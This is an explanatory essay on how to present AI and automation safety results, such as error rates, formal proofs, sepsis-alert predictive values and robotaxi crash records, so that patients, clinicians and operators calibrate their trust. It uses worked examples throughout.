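# Explaining the results of safety analysis to users, clinicians and operators, and the effect on trust

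## What safety analysis produces and what trust should track

Safety analysis is any work that produces evidence about how often, when and how badly a system can fail. Engineers apply it to autopilots, diagnostic software, investment tools and AI assistants, and report the results as error rates, probability bounds, logical formulas and structured arguments. Most people who depend on these systems cannot read such results, but they still have to decide whether to follow an alarm, override a recommendation or buy a product, and the evidence should inform those decisions. Explaining the results means restating them so that a particular reader can understand and act on them, without making the system look safer or more dangerous than the evidence shows.

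### Four kinds of result

A test statistic is a count or rate that testers get by trying the system on a set of cases. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) uses the illustration of a classifier that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. A single overall figure would hide that gap. No test statistic shows whether the tested cases resemble the reader's own, because testers try a finite set of inputs and real use involves far more.

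A probabilistic guarantee is a proved statement that something holds with at least, or at most, a given probability under stated assumptions. A tool that predicts the length of hospital stays might carry a guarantee that its range of days contains the true length for at least 90% of patients, provided that new patients resemble those in the data the developers used to set the range. A clinician still has to judge whether that assumption holds for the patients now on their ward, and can't tell from the guarantee whether a particular patient's stay will fall outside the range.

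Formal verification produces a proof that a model of a system meets a written specification for every input considered. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an automated investment adviser, where a proof could show that every risk-averse customer receives a low-risk portfolio, whatever else the customer enters. The paper describes this reliability as absolute, which is fair only for the property in the specification. A low-risk portfolio can still lose money, and the proof does not show that the engineers' definition of "low risk" matches the customer's.

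A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The evidence often includes test statistics and proofs. A hospital might argue that its software for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is safe enough for adult wards because tests on its own patients found few missed cases, nurses examine every patient anyway, and staff have a procedure for outages. Any of these premises could be false, or could become false later, for example if the hospital cuts its night staff and nurses can no longer examine every patient.

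### The people who need the results

Patients and members of the public usually have the least basis for judging a system's output. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) describes a hypothetical symptom-checking app with two users, a patient named Eric and a primary care doctor named Jessie. Both see the same suggested diagnosis. Jessie can compare it with her own diagnosis, but Eric cannot make one, so he is likely to rely on a rule of thumb, such as that machines are more reliable than people, or that the app must be good because it agrees with what he already suspected.

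Clinicians have medical knowledge but often know little about AI. Operators, such as drivers, pilots and ship crews, may know their equipment well but have only seconds to use that knowledge, so much of the explaining has to happen before they start. Managers who buy and oversee systems decide on behalf of other people. Schlicker and colleagues point out that managers' standards follow business goals such as profit, cost and employee satisfaction, and may differ from those of the staff who will work with the product.

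Once end users have judged that a system is good enough in general, they must also judge each output, which managers rarely have to do. A nurse cannot tell from a documented accuracy of 95% whether the alert on the screen is one of the 5% that are wrong.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most common definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and between people and machines. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A user who can check every answer without effort, or who loses nothing if the answer is wrong, has little need to trust.

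Trustworthiness is how reliable a system is for a given purpose, whatever anyone believes about it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) likewise distinguishes trust, an attitude of the person, from trustworthiness, a property of the thing they trust. Whether a system is reliable enough depends on the purpose. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two users who each ask whether a diagnostic system will do better than they would alone. A novice might reasonably accept 85% accuracy, while an expert might hold out for 95%, so the same system could be trustworthy enough for the novice but not for the expert.

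Reliance is whether a person follows the system's output, checks it or ignores it. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because switching it on takes too long, or follow a system they doubt because they have no time to do anything else. A questionnaire about trust and a log of what people did can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same group.

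In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse, meaning over-reliance on automation, from disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse. Here, over-reliance means following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. People who ignore such an alarm are right that it is often false, but they will also ignore it when the danger is real.

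Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's real reliability. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below. They also consider resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when capability changes; it is poor when a large drop in performance produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is how well trust matches the reliability of a particular part of the system at a particular moment. For example, a driver might trust lane-keeping on a dry motorway and distrust it in snow. Someone whose trust is right on average can still have poor resolution and specificity, and will then trust the system too much when it is unusually weak.

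### Why more trust is the wrong aim

Suppose two hospitals each use a diagnostic aid, and the doctors at both diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own. Aid A is right in 95% of cases and Aid B in 60%. At first the doctors follow their aid in half the cases, chosen without regard to whether the aid is right, and use their own judgement in the rest. Then both hospitals post the same notice, which says "This system has passed extensive safety checks." The doctors at both now follow their aid in 90% of cases.

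| | Correct before the notice | Correct after the notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A (950 right in 1,000) | 875 | 935 | +60 |
| Aid B (600 right in 1,000) | 700 | 620 | −80 |

The numbers are invented, but the calculation works for any numbers. The effect of the notice equals the increase in following multiplied by the difference between the system's accuracy and the doctor's own. If the system is less accurate than the doctor, any increase in following does harm. A survey of trust would record a success at both hospitals. If the notices had given each aid's accuracy beside the doctors' own, and the doctors had acted on it, those with Aid A would have always followed it and reached 950, and those with Aid B would have ignored it and reached 800. Doctors who could also tell which individual outputs were wrong would do better still.

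The calculation also applies within a single hospital. With the same software, a notice that improves the results of a novice who is right 70% of the time will worsen those of a specialist who is right 97% of the time.

Lee and See advise designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, note that increasing trust was once crucial for getting people to adopt technology, but argue that over-reliance has since become a problem too. When interpreting their questionnaire, they treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign and moderate to high trust as healthy. That range is a sensible default for a decent system but too high for Aid B.

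### How a result reaches a person's judgement

A true result can improve the calibration of trust only by changing what someone believes. Schlicker and colleagues describe how this happens in their trustworthiness assessment model, adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another. Nobody can observe another person's extraversion directly, so observers infer it from talkativeness or colourful clothes, and may be mistaken. Schlicker and colleagues argue that a system's actual trustworthiness cannot be observed directly either. People infer it from pieces of evidence called cues, such as an accuracy figure, an error message, a certification label or a company logo. The resulting perceived trustworthiness may not match the system's actual trustworthiness.

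The match depends on four conditions, two on the side of the system and two on the side of the person:

- **Relevance.** The cue must vary with real trustworthiness. Performance on the task does. A humanlike manner does not, since a designer can add one to any product, yet it strongly affects what people think.
- **Availability.** The person must have access to the cue. The quality of the training data may be highly relevant, and users seldom have any information about it.
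- **Detection.** The person must notice the cue. A developer can publish a description of the training data behind a faint link that nobody opens.
- **Utilisation.** The person must interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which lay people gave more weight to a handful of their own experiences with a system than to large-scale tests, and others in which early errors counted for more than later ones.

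Failure on any one of these spoils the judgement. Formal proofs are a good test of the last, because they are about as relevant as evidence can be and almost no layperson can read one. Tausch and colleagues asked 520 online participants to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Some read that their automated adviser was certified by a reliable agency, some that it was formally verified, and some neither; a comparison group had a human adviser. The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust in the adviser. Trust did change substantially with whether the investment then succeeded or failed, although a single outcome is weak evidence about an adviser.

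Users of everyday products can also notice a cue without drawing a conclusion from it. In *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 US Reddit users an AI assistant that displayed either one function or three, with or without a short rationale. People who saw three functions perceived the assistant as more multifunctional, but no other main effect survived statistical correction across the six outcomes. Participants may have been right not to infer more, since a longer list of functions is poor evidence of reliability. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people use the information they see.

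The model also distinguishes accurate judgements from justified ones. A user can notice every available cue, weigh each correctly and still be wrong because the developer never released the one that mattered, and retraining the user would not fix that. The model is a conceptual proposal, and Schlicker and colleagues say that each of its concepts still needs empirical testing. An early application by Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues fits the model reasonably well. Trust in the AI system they studied ranged from none to complete, and people's own standards, how they found and used cues, and the involvement of third parties in testing all helped to explain the differences.

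Most readers learn about a safety result second-hand. For example, a designer tests the system and reports figures to a certification body, the certifier issues a label, a manager sees the label and praises the product to staff, and the staff tell one another. Schlicker and colleagues call these reports secondary cues. They save people from repeating the analysis, but they lose information. If the designer reports only overall accuracy, the certifier may never learn how many real cases the system misses. People in the chain also apply different standards, so a buyer may take a "trustworthy AI" label to mean the system is accurate when the certifier meant that it is fair and protects privacy.

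### The explainer's advantage

Whoever explains a safety result nearly always knows more than the reader and often gains from the reader's trust. Manzini and colleagues describe both problems with AI assistants. Users know less than developers about how the technology works, what it optimises for and what safety checks it has undergone, and developers have commercial interests that may compete with those of users. For example, a user might believe that an assistant books holidays to suit their tastes when its developers designed it to favour hotels that pay for access. Managers who have already bought a system are in a similar position to developers when they explain its safety to their staff.

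A reader can therefore reasonably judge the source along with the content. Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it), and under purpose they include whether the other party has a motive to lie. Software developers seem to reason this way and to want a person who will answer for the work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed people who review proposed code changes and found that 57.5% looked to the expertise of the human who had prompted the AI when judging AI-written changes, while only 32.3% looked to the reputation of the AI tool.

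Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if its maker uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's real qualities, and it leads the intended readers to well-calibrated trust. A true statement can fail this test if its audience misreads it. To discourage deception, they borrow the idea from evolutionary biology that signals stay reliable when they take more resources than a weak animal has. They recommend that industry favour expensive cues, such as audit trails and independent certification, over cheap ones, such as a bare accuracy figure. They concede that the expense could shut out smaller companies. A large company can also afford to deceive, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example. The notice in the two hospitals costs nothing to print, and the maker of Aid B has at least as much reason to print it as the maker of Aid A.

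## Working out what each reader needs to know

The doctors in the two hospitals needed only to know how their diagnostic aid's accuracy compared with their own, but other readers need other facts. Whoever explains a result can find those facts by working out what decision the reader faces, what would change that decision, and the least information that would change it. The main message can leave out any fact that could not change the decision.

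### One finding for three readers

Suppose a hospital uses software that marks nodules, small spots that may be early cancer, on CT scans of the lungs. Testers try it on 400 scans that each show one nodule, and the software misses 48. Radiologists who read the same scans without it also miss 48, so the two look equally good. But the result depends on the scanner. On 200 scans from newer machines the software misses 12 nodules and the radiologists miss 24. On 200 scans from older machines the software misses 36 and the radiologists again miss 24. The hospital has three scanners, and Scanner 3 is an older one. (These are made-up numbers.)

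| Reader | Decision | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with a clear result from Scanner 3 | Whether to go back to the doctor if symptoms continue | "A radiologist read your scan and found no nodules. We also check scans with software, but it works less well with the scanner you had. Any reading can miss a nodule, so see your doctor again if you are still coughing in three weeks." |
| Radiologist | Whether to drop a suspicion because the software has not marked the spot | "On older scanners like Scanner 3 the software missed 36 nodules in 200. Radiologists working alone missed 24. If you suspect a nodule on a Scanner 3 image, follow it up even if the software has not marked it. On newer scanners the software missed 12 in 200." |
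| Hospital's AI committee | Whether to allow the software on Scanner 3, and on what terms | "The software missed 36 of 200 nodules on older scanners and 12 of 200 on newer ones. The true gap is probably between 6 and 18 percentage points. About 100 patients a year have a nodule on a Scanner 3 image. We expect the software to miss about 18 of these, and radiologists working alone to miss about 12. The maker has not found the cause. We can switch the software off for this scanner only." |

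The patient's message leaves out the miss rates because a patient who is still coughing should go back whichever rate applies. The committee needs the rates because its choice depends on how large the problem is. It also makes sense to write to the committee first. If it switches the software off for Scanner 3, the radiologists need to know only that, and the second sentence of the patient's message can be removed.

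The radiologist's message assumes that the radiologist reads the image before looking at the software's output. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. Several radiologists said they read the image first, then looked at the software's output and went back to the image to compare. Agreement made them more confident in their first reading. For someone who works like this, the older scanner matters most when the software marks nothing, because that result is weaker evidence than usual. A radiologist who looked at the software's marks first would instead need a warning to search the unmarked areas as well.

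### Judging the wording

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, propose judging messages like these by the maxims of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language who argued that people in conversation normally cooperate towards a shared purpose. Under these maxims, a speaker should be relevant, give as much information as the purpose requires and no more (quantity), say nothing they believe false or lack evidence for (quality), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). Kaas and Habli consider relevance perhaps the most important of these for safety.

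Their main example is software that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a ventilator. One developer might tell another that the software is safe to deploy because its AUC is 0.94, and not need to explain further. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the software gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who is ready than to a randomly chosen patient who is not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A clinician may need that definition, and may also need an explanation of how the figure relates to safe use.

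How much information is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation. Kaas and Habli's proposal needs correcting on this point, because it assumes that the system is safe and takes the purpose to be persuading the listener of that. In one of their imagined conversations, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the software will predict correctly. The clinician replies that there are always risks, that the machine only assists, that its predictions are consistent with clinical judgement, and that the clinician is confident in it. Kaas and Habli find this answer sufficient for a patient without a medical or technical background. It may well persuade the patient, but it leaves out how often the software is wrong and what the staff will do if they remove the tube too early. If the purpose is to help the patient judge the risk, a clinician who follows the same maxims has to include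 both facts.

In another of Kaas and Habli's conversations, which works better, a regulator asks for evidence on whether the software performs differently without data on ethnicity, gender and age, and the developer admits that they have not trained such a version. Kaas and Habli invented all the conversations and did not test the maxims on real readers.

The maxims also depend on the speaker being cooperative, and a company with something to sell may not be. If the maker of the nodule software truthfully announces that the software missed only 12 of 200 nodules on newer scanners, a listener who expects cooperation will conclude that the maker has nothing worse to report about older ones.

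Kaas and Habli also claim that knowledge of an AI system's safety is always fallible. People can know that a system is safe, in the ordinary sense of having a true belief with good grounds, but they cannot be certain of it. Part of the argument applies to any safety case, because new facts can overturn the conclusion of an informal argument even if nobody has made a logical mistake. The ventilator software may be safe in one hospital with trained staff but unsafe in another hospital or with untrained staff. The rest concerns AI in particular. Developers cannot fully specify how a trained system should behave or read its reasoning from its inner workings, and hospitals in London and Tokyo may use the same system on very different patients.

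Writers should avoid saying "the software is safe" without qualification. Adding that no system is perfect hardly helps, because that is true of every system and gives the reader no reason to treat this one differently. It is more useful to state the conditions behind the result, for instance that testers used scans of adults from two hospitals, and which changes would call for a reassessment, such as a software update or a new scanner.

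Kaas and Habli also separate the measured facts from the judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An engineer might call a lift safe enough because its cables are a hundred times stronger than the load requires, while someone else might insist on a thousand times. Readers who are told only that the lift is "safe enough" can't see which standard was used. A hospital can avoid this problem by publishing the number of missed nodules alongside the acceptable limit and the name of the body that set it.

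### What the public asks for

Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) describes research for the UK government on how to talk to the public about assurance, which means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The researchers recruited 35 people with varied backgrounds and levels of confidence with technology. Each person joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. In the second, they discussed assurance terms as applied to healthcare, lesson planning, unlocking a phone with face recognition, and driverless cars.

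Most participants wanted a quick way to judge a product. They said they usually go by the brand, what friends and family use, how well made something looks, or a certification mark such as the British Lion on eggs. They had little interest in how a certifier works, and most were satisfied to know that someone had checked the product. They asked for more detail about many of the terms only after long discussion. The researchers point out that participants already used products such as Alexa without that detail.

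They cared a good deal about who did the checking, and wanted an independent body with expertise in AI and no profit to make from it. Of three kinds of certification, they liked "an AI product developed by a certified AI company" least, because they assumed that the developers would be checking themselves. The same suspicion affected their reactions to technical terms. "Performance testing" sounded like something a company does to improve its product for its own benefit. "Validation" reassured them, partly because the explanation they read mentioned an independent check. "Formal verification" did little to reassure them, and many thought it was jargon, which may help to explain why, in the experiment with automated investment advisers, it barely affected trust.

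Assurance did not settle participants' worries about uses they saw as dangerous. Even participants who were confident with technology doubted that driverless cars would be safe after thorough testing, and some would consider using one only after the cars were common and had a long public record. One man worried that "you could be driving along the motorway and you get a glitch". He could not learn from a certificate that the car met a standard what the car would do if that happened. Waiting for other people's experience is a reasonable way to learn about failures too rare to show up in tests. Some objections had little to do with safety. Several participants disliked the idea of AI replacing doctors, and evidence that the AI works would not change that.

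Thinks Insight & Strategy recommends telling the public who did the assurance rather than what they did. This is sensible for unlocking a phone, where the user has no decision left to make. It would not help the patient from Scanner 3, who needs to know when to come back. The researchers also recorded how reassuring people found each term, but the notice about Aid B might have scored well on that measure too. Experiments on certificates are better evidence of whether such marks change people's judgement.

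Technical detail can put off the readers who are least able to use it. In a 2022 study, *Social Explainability of AI*, Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues showed 350 UK adults online adverts with different explanations of why an AI system had chosen each advert. The technical explanation listed factors and weights, such as 25% for the time of day and 20% for search history. The social explanations said, for example, that the UK's data protection regulator had certified the system, or that the company would not pass on the user's data. Some of these added a little technical context by saying that the user had searched for a related product. Participants rated from 0 to 5 how confident they were in the system and how much they liked using it for decisions.

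People who rated their own digital skills lowest trusted the system least when they saw the purely technical explanation. The same explanation produced more trust among those who rated their skills highest. Explanations that combined social and technical information did better overall than purely social ones. The low-skill group was small, about 62 people, and Kroeger and colleagues measured trust without testing whether anyone understood the explanations. They also did not tailor the adverts to the participants, so the system had no real performance against which to judge whether people's trust was justified. Someone who distrusts a list of unexplained percentages may be reacting sensibly. The experiment is a reason not to give such a list to everyone, but it does not show that a reassuring sentence about a regulator leaves people better informed.

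### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians have more decisions to make about a system than most of the public, and they ask for more information. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands for *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The clinicians wanted to know which patients a model's training data included and which it left out, so that they could compare them with their own patients. One gave the example of a model that does not apply to pregnant patients or people with a body mass index over 30.

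Mingels and colleagues give an example of why such limits matter. The INFLUENCE tool estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have finished treatment. When others used it for decisions about initial treatment, which it was not designed for, they got inadequate recommendations.

Performance figures were harder for the clinicians to use. One said a model with an AUC of 0.88 could still be bad if its balance between missed cases and false alarms did not suit the clinical question. Another could work out what such a figure meant but not whether it was good. An AI expert conceded that developers try to maximize the AUC even though it describes the whole population, as does the overall count of 48 missed nodules.

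Mingels, Piehl and colleagues later returned to the same interviews in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (2026). They report that clinicians cared less about how a model works than about what to do with its output, including how much weight to give it beside their own judgement. The AI experts focused on performance metrics and technical settings. *Trust in Transparency* (2025) describes a similar division in research on explainable AI, between diagnostic explanations that help developers find faults and actionable ones that help non-technical users make decisions.

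The second analysis also criticises the first for assuming that clinicians hesitate over AI because they lack information. Many clinicians relied on their institution to evaluate the software, and some learned about it by experimenting. One would enter an age of 70 for an unusually vigorous 80-year-old to see how a fitter patient might respond to treatment. A developer who considered only whether clinicians would follow the output would not have foreseen this, and the model's test results may not hold for patients whose age the clinician has changed. The only way to discover such practices is to ask people how they use the software or watch them.

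The Thai radiologists had all used their software daily for about four years, and they too asked about its weak points. One wanted to know "the range of what it's good and not good at". They had already learned some of this from experience, such as that software may mistake nipple shadows or the leads of a heart monitor for disease. A hospital could teach this to new radiologists on their first day. The AI experts in Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong's study also wanted to explain limits and details of the training data, so the two professions don't always differ as much as the Dutch interviews suggest.

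A limit matters more when an error would do more harm. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed five of the nine people who screen patients for a Danish online psychiatry clinic. The psychologists tried software that suggests which of four conditions to treat. They were fairly willing to let it send clear cases on to an interview, where a person would catch a mistake. They did not want it to turn anyone away or make a diagnosis, and they wanted to be sure it took suicide risk into account. They also wanted the software, once deployed, to notify them when they should not trust it.

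They also asked for evidence that the model was valid, which the researchers had not given them. They had begun to trust the model anyway, largely because it agreed with them. One psychologist saw the problem with this: "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well".

These interviews are good evidence of what clinicians want but weak evidence of what would help them. The samples are small, and only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited to the Dutch study took part. More importantly, none of the researchers measured whether people made better decisions once they had the information they asked for. Some of that information might not help at all. A Dutch clinician wanted to know the number of patients in the training data to estimate how good a model was, but a very large dataset could still contain hardly any images from older scanners. People may also not ask for something useful because they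 don't know it exists.

### A short statement first, with detail on request

The same page may have to serve readers who want a quick answer and readers who want the test protocol. The usual solution is layered disclosure, in which everyone sees a short statement and can open more detail if they want it. In *Progressive Disclosure*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen describes the equivalent technique in interface design, which is to show the most important options first and the specialised ones only when the user asks. He argues that this helps novices learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need only one extra click.

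The Dutch clinicians asked for something similar. They differed in how much they wanted to read, and most had little time. They suggested blocks of information that would open on demand, with links to the validation papers. This layered format also suits patients. A patient from Scanner 3 might want the miss rates out of curiosity or because they are considering a complaint, and the hospital can provide the rates without putting them in everyone's letter.

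Nielsen's evidence concerns menus and settings, though, and missing a safety limit can do more harm than missing an advanced print setting. A radiologist who never opens the page about older scanners, for example, may dismiss a real nodule. The clinicians in the Dutch study expected their colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers, and one said that people would hardly look at references. Developers also have a commercial reason to put bad news in the lower layers.

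The first layer should therefore contain the facts that matter to the reader's decision, even if they are technical or unwelcome. For the radiologist, these include the higher miss rate on Scanner 3, while the margin of error and the test method can go in a lower layer. Developers should not make this choice alone. One of the AI experts told Mingels and colleagues that a developer without much clinical background finds it very hard to judge which limits are critical.

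Another option is to build the limit into the software, so that nobody has to open anything. Some of the AI experts proposed blocking predictions for patients outside the model's scope or showing a pop-up warning. The clinicians were divided, with some wanting to judge the scope themselves and others expecting to tire of pop-ups and stop reading them. A warning about Scanner 3 might avoid this fatigue, because scan files normally record which machine made them and the software could show the warning only on the affected images. But if most of the hospital's scans came from Scanner 3, the radiologists would soon ignore that warning too.

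## Turning test results into risks people can understand

Radiologists who stop reading a warning have often learned from experience that it seldom matters. The accuracy figures that developers publish don't directly show what share of alarms are right. To work that out, a reader has to combine two percentages with the base rate, which is how common the problem is among the cases the system checks. Most people get this calculation wrong, and so do most doctors in experiments, so it is better to do it for them.

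### A sepsis alert in whole numbers

The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients on their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when a score passes a threshold. Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 a University of Michigan team published an external validation, a test by people other than the developer. About 7% of admissions in the study involved sepsis. The model triggered alerts for 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and did not trigger alerts for 83% of patients without sepsis (its specificity).

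Someone who reads "83%" may conclude that an alert is 83% likely to be right. Counting patients corrects this. Out of 1,000 admissions, about 70 patients have sepsis and 930 do not. The software raises an alert for 23 of the 70 (33%) and misses the other 47. It also raises an alert for 158 of the 930 (17%).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
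| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

So 23 of the 181 alerts are right, or about one in eight, a share called the positive predictive value. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study in two Texas emergency departments, gives the published value as 12%, which differs slightly from 23 in 181 because of rounding.

The table also shows that the software gave nurses little information. A patient's chance of sepsis was 7% before the software's result was known, 13% if there was an alert, and still 6% (47 of 819) if there was none. A useful message for the ward would have been: "About one alert in eight is for a patient with sepsis. The software misses two cases in three, so keep checking patients who have no alert."

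That message would be wrong on a ward with a different base rate. If only 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 7 correct alerts and 167 false ones, so one alert in 25 would be right.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies at three sites had better results, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The review also pooled independent studies with a total of 922,754 cases and got an AUC of 0.65. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the researchers thought too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. An explanation of a miss rate therefore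 has to include what the testers counted as a case.

The 2021 figures do not apply to the current product. Epic released a second version in November 2022, which learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. With thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's alerts were correct, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% of the old version's. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

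The lowest of those results, 13%, came from Michigan and is almost the same as the 2021 figure. But the new version caught 60% of cases instead of 33%, so a reader who saw only the positive predictive value would miss most of the improvement. Staff need to know both how many alarms are right and how many cases get no alarm.

### Why counts work better than percentages

"23 of 181 alerts are right" is a natural frequency, a risk given as a count of cases. In the best-known test of this format on doctors, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998, *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences*) asked 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf to work out the positive predictive values of four diagnostic tests. The physicians got the right answer in 10% of cases when the information came as percentages and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies.

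In the percentage version of one of the four problems, which concerned mammograms, 1% of women have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 10% of women without cancer also test positive. *Simple tools for understanding risks* reports that when doctors read this version and estimated the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer, their answers ranged from 1% to 90%. Expressed as counts, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. So do 99 of the 990 women without cancer. This means that 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, or about 7.5%.

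The counts make the problem easier because they already include the base rate. The 99 false alarms outnumber the 8 correct ones because far more women are healthy than have cancer, and the reader only has to add and divide. The percentages don't show how many women have cancer. The 80% refers to women with cancer and the 10% to women without it, and a reader who misses that difference will treat the two as comparable.

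Training also helps. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues of 160 gynaecologists, in which 21% solved a mammogram problem of this kind before training and 87% solved it after learning to translate percentages into counts. The gain is large, but it comes from tests before and after a lesson by the method's leading advocate, and doctors may forget what they learned.

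Later evidence shows that most people still get Bayesian reasoning problems wrong when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. A meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, which pooled the results of 35 articles, found that on average 4% of participants solved such problems with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) start from this result in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*. They found that many of those who answered wrongly had converted the counts back into percentages before calculating, probably because school had taught them to handle probability that way.

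Two publications in 2011 seemed to disagree about whether natural frequencies help. A Cochrane review concluded that health professionals and consumers understood them better than probabilities. An article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* concluded that they were not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatments. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, argues that the review and the article used different definitions. The advantage he and Hoffrage had found applies when someone must reason backwards, from an alarm to the chance that it is right. For someone who only needs to know how many patients get a headache from a drug, "3%" may work as well as "3 in 100".

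In nearly all these experiments, participants had to do the arithmetic themselves. A hospital can spare its staff this work by printing the answer, "23 of 181 alerts are right", and keeping the table available for anyone who wants to check it. The experiments give good reason to expect that people will understand this sentence. But they measured whether people's estimates were correct, so they don't show how doctors then treat patients.

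### What a clean record shows

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, its failure rate may be zero, or it may be low enough that none happened to occur in those trials.

To find out how high the rate could be, let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

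(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost equal to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a failure put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3 in 1,000. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would finish without a failure. A fair statement for users would be, "We saw no failures in 1,000 trials. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000." A company that runs the system 100,000 times a year should therefore be ready for as many as 300 failures a year.

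*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the human rate) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than only setting an upper limit, would take 8.8 billion miles.

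Robotaxis have now driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 58, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

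There is much less evidence on deaths alone. At the national rate from 2013, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would barely establish that Waymo's cars have a lower death rate. Waymo's headline figures don't separate deaths from serious injuries.

The same problem affects results for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in any of them. But the rule of three gives a different upper limit on the crash rate for each city, because Waymo drove a different number of miles in each.

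| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Human serious-injury crashes per million miles | Upper limit for Waymo after zero crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

The upper limit is far below the human rate in Los Angeles, just below it in Austin, and above it in Atlanta. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of a clean record over the distance Waymo drove in Atlanta. Results from the other cities make it likely that Waymo is safer than human drivers there too, but the Atlanta record alone doesn't establish it.

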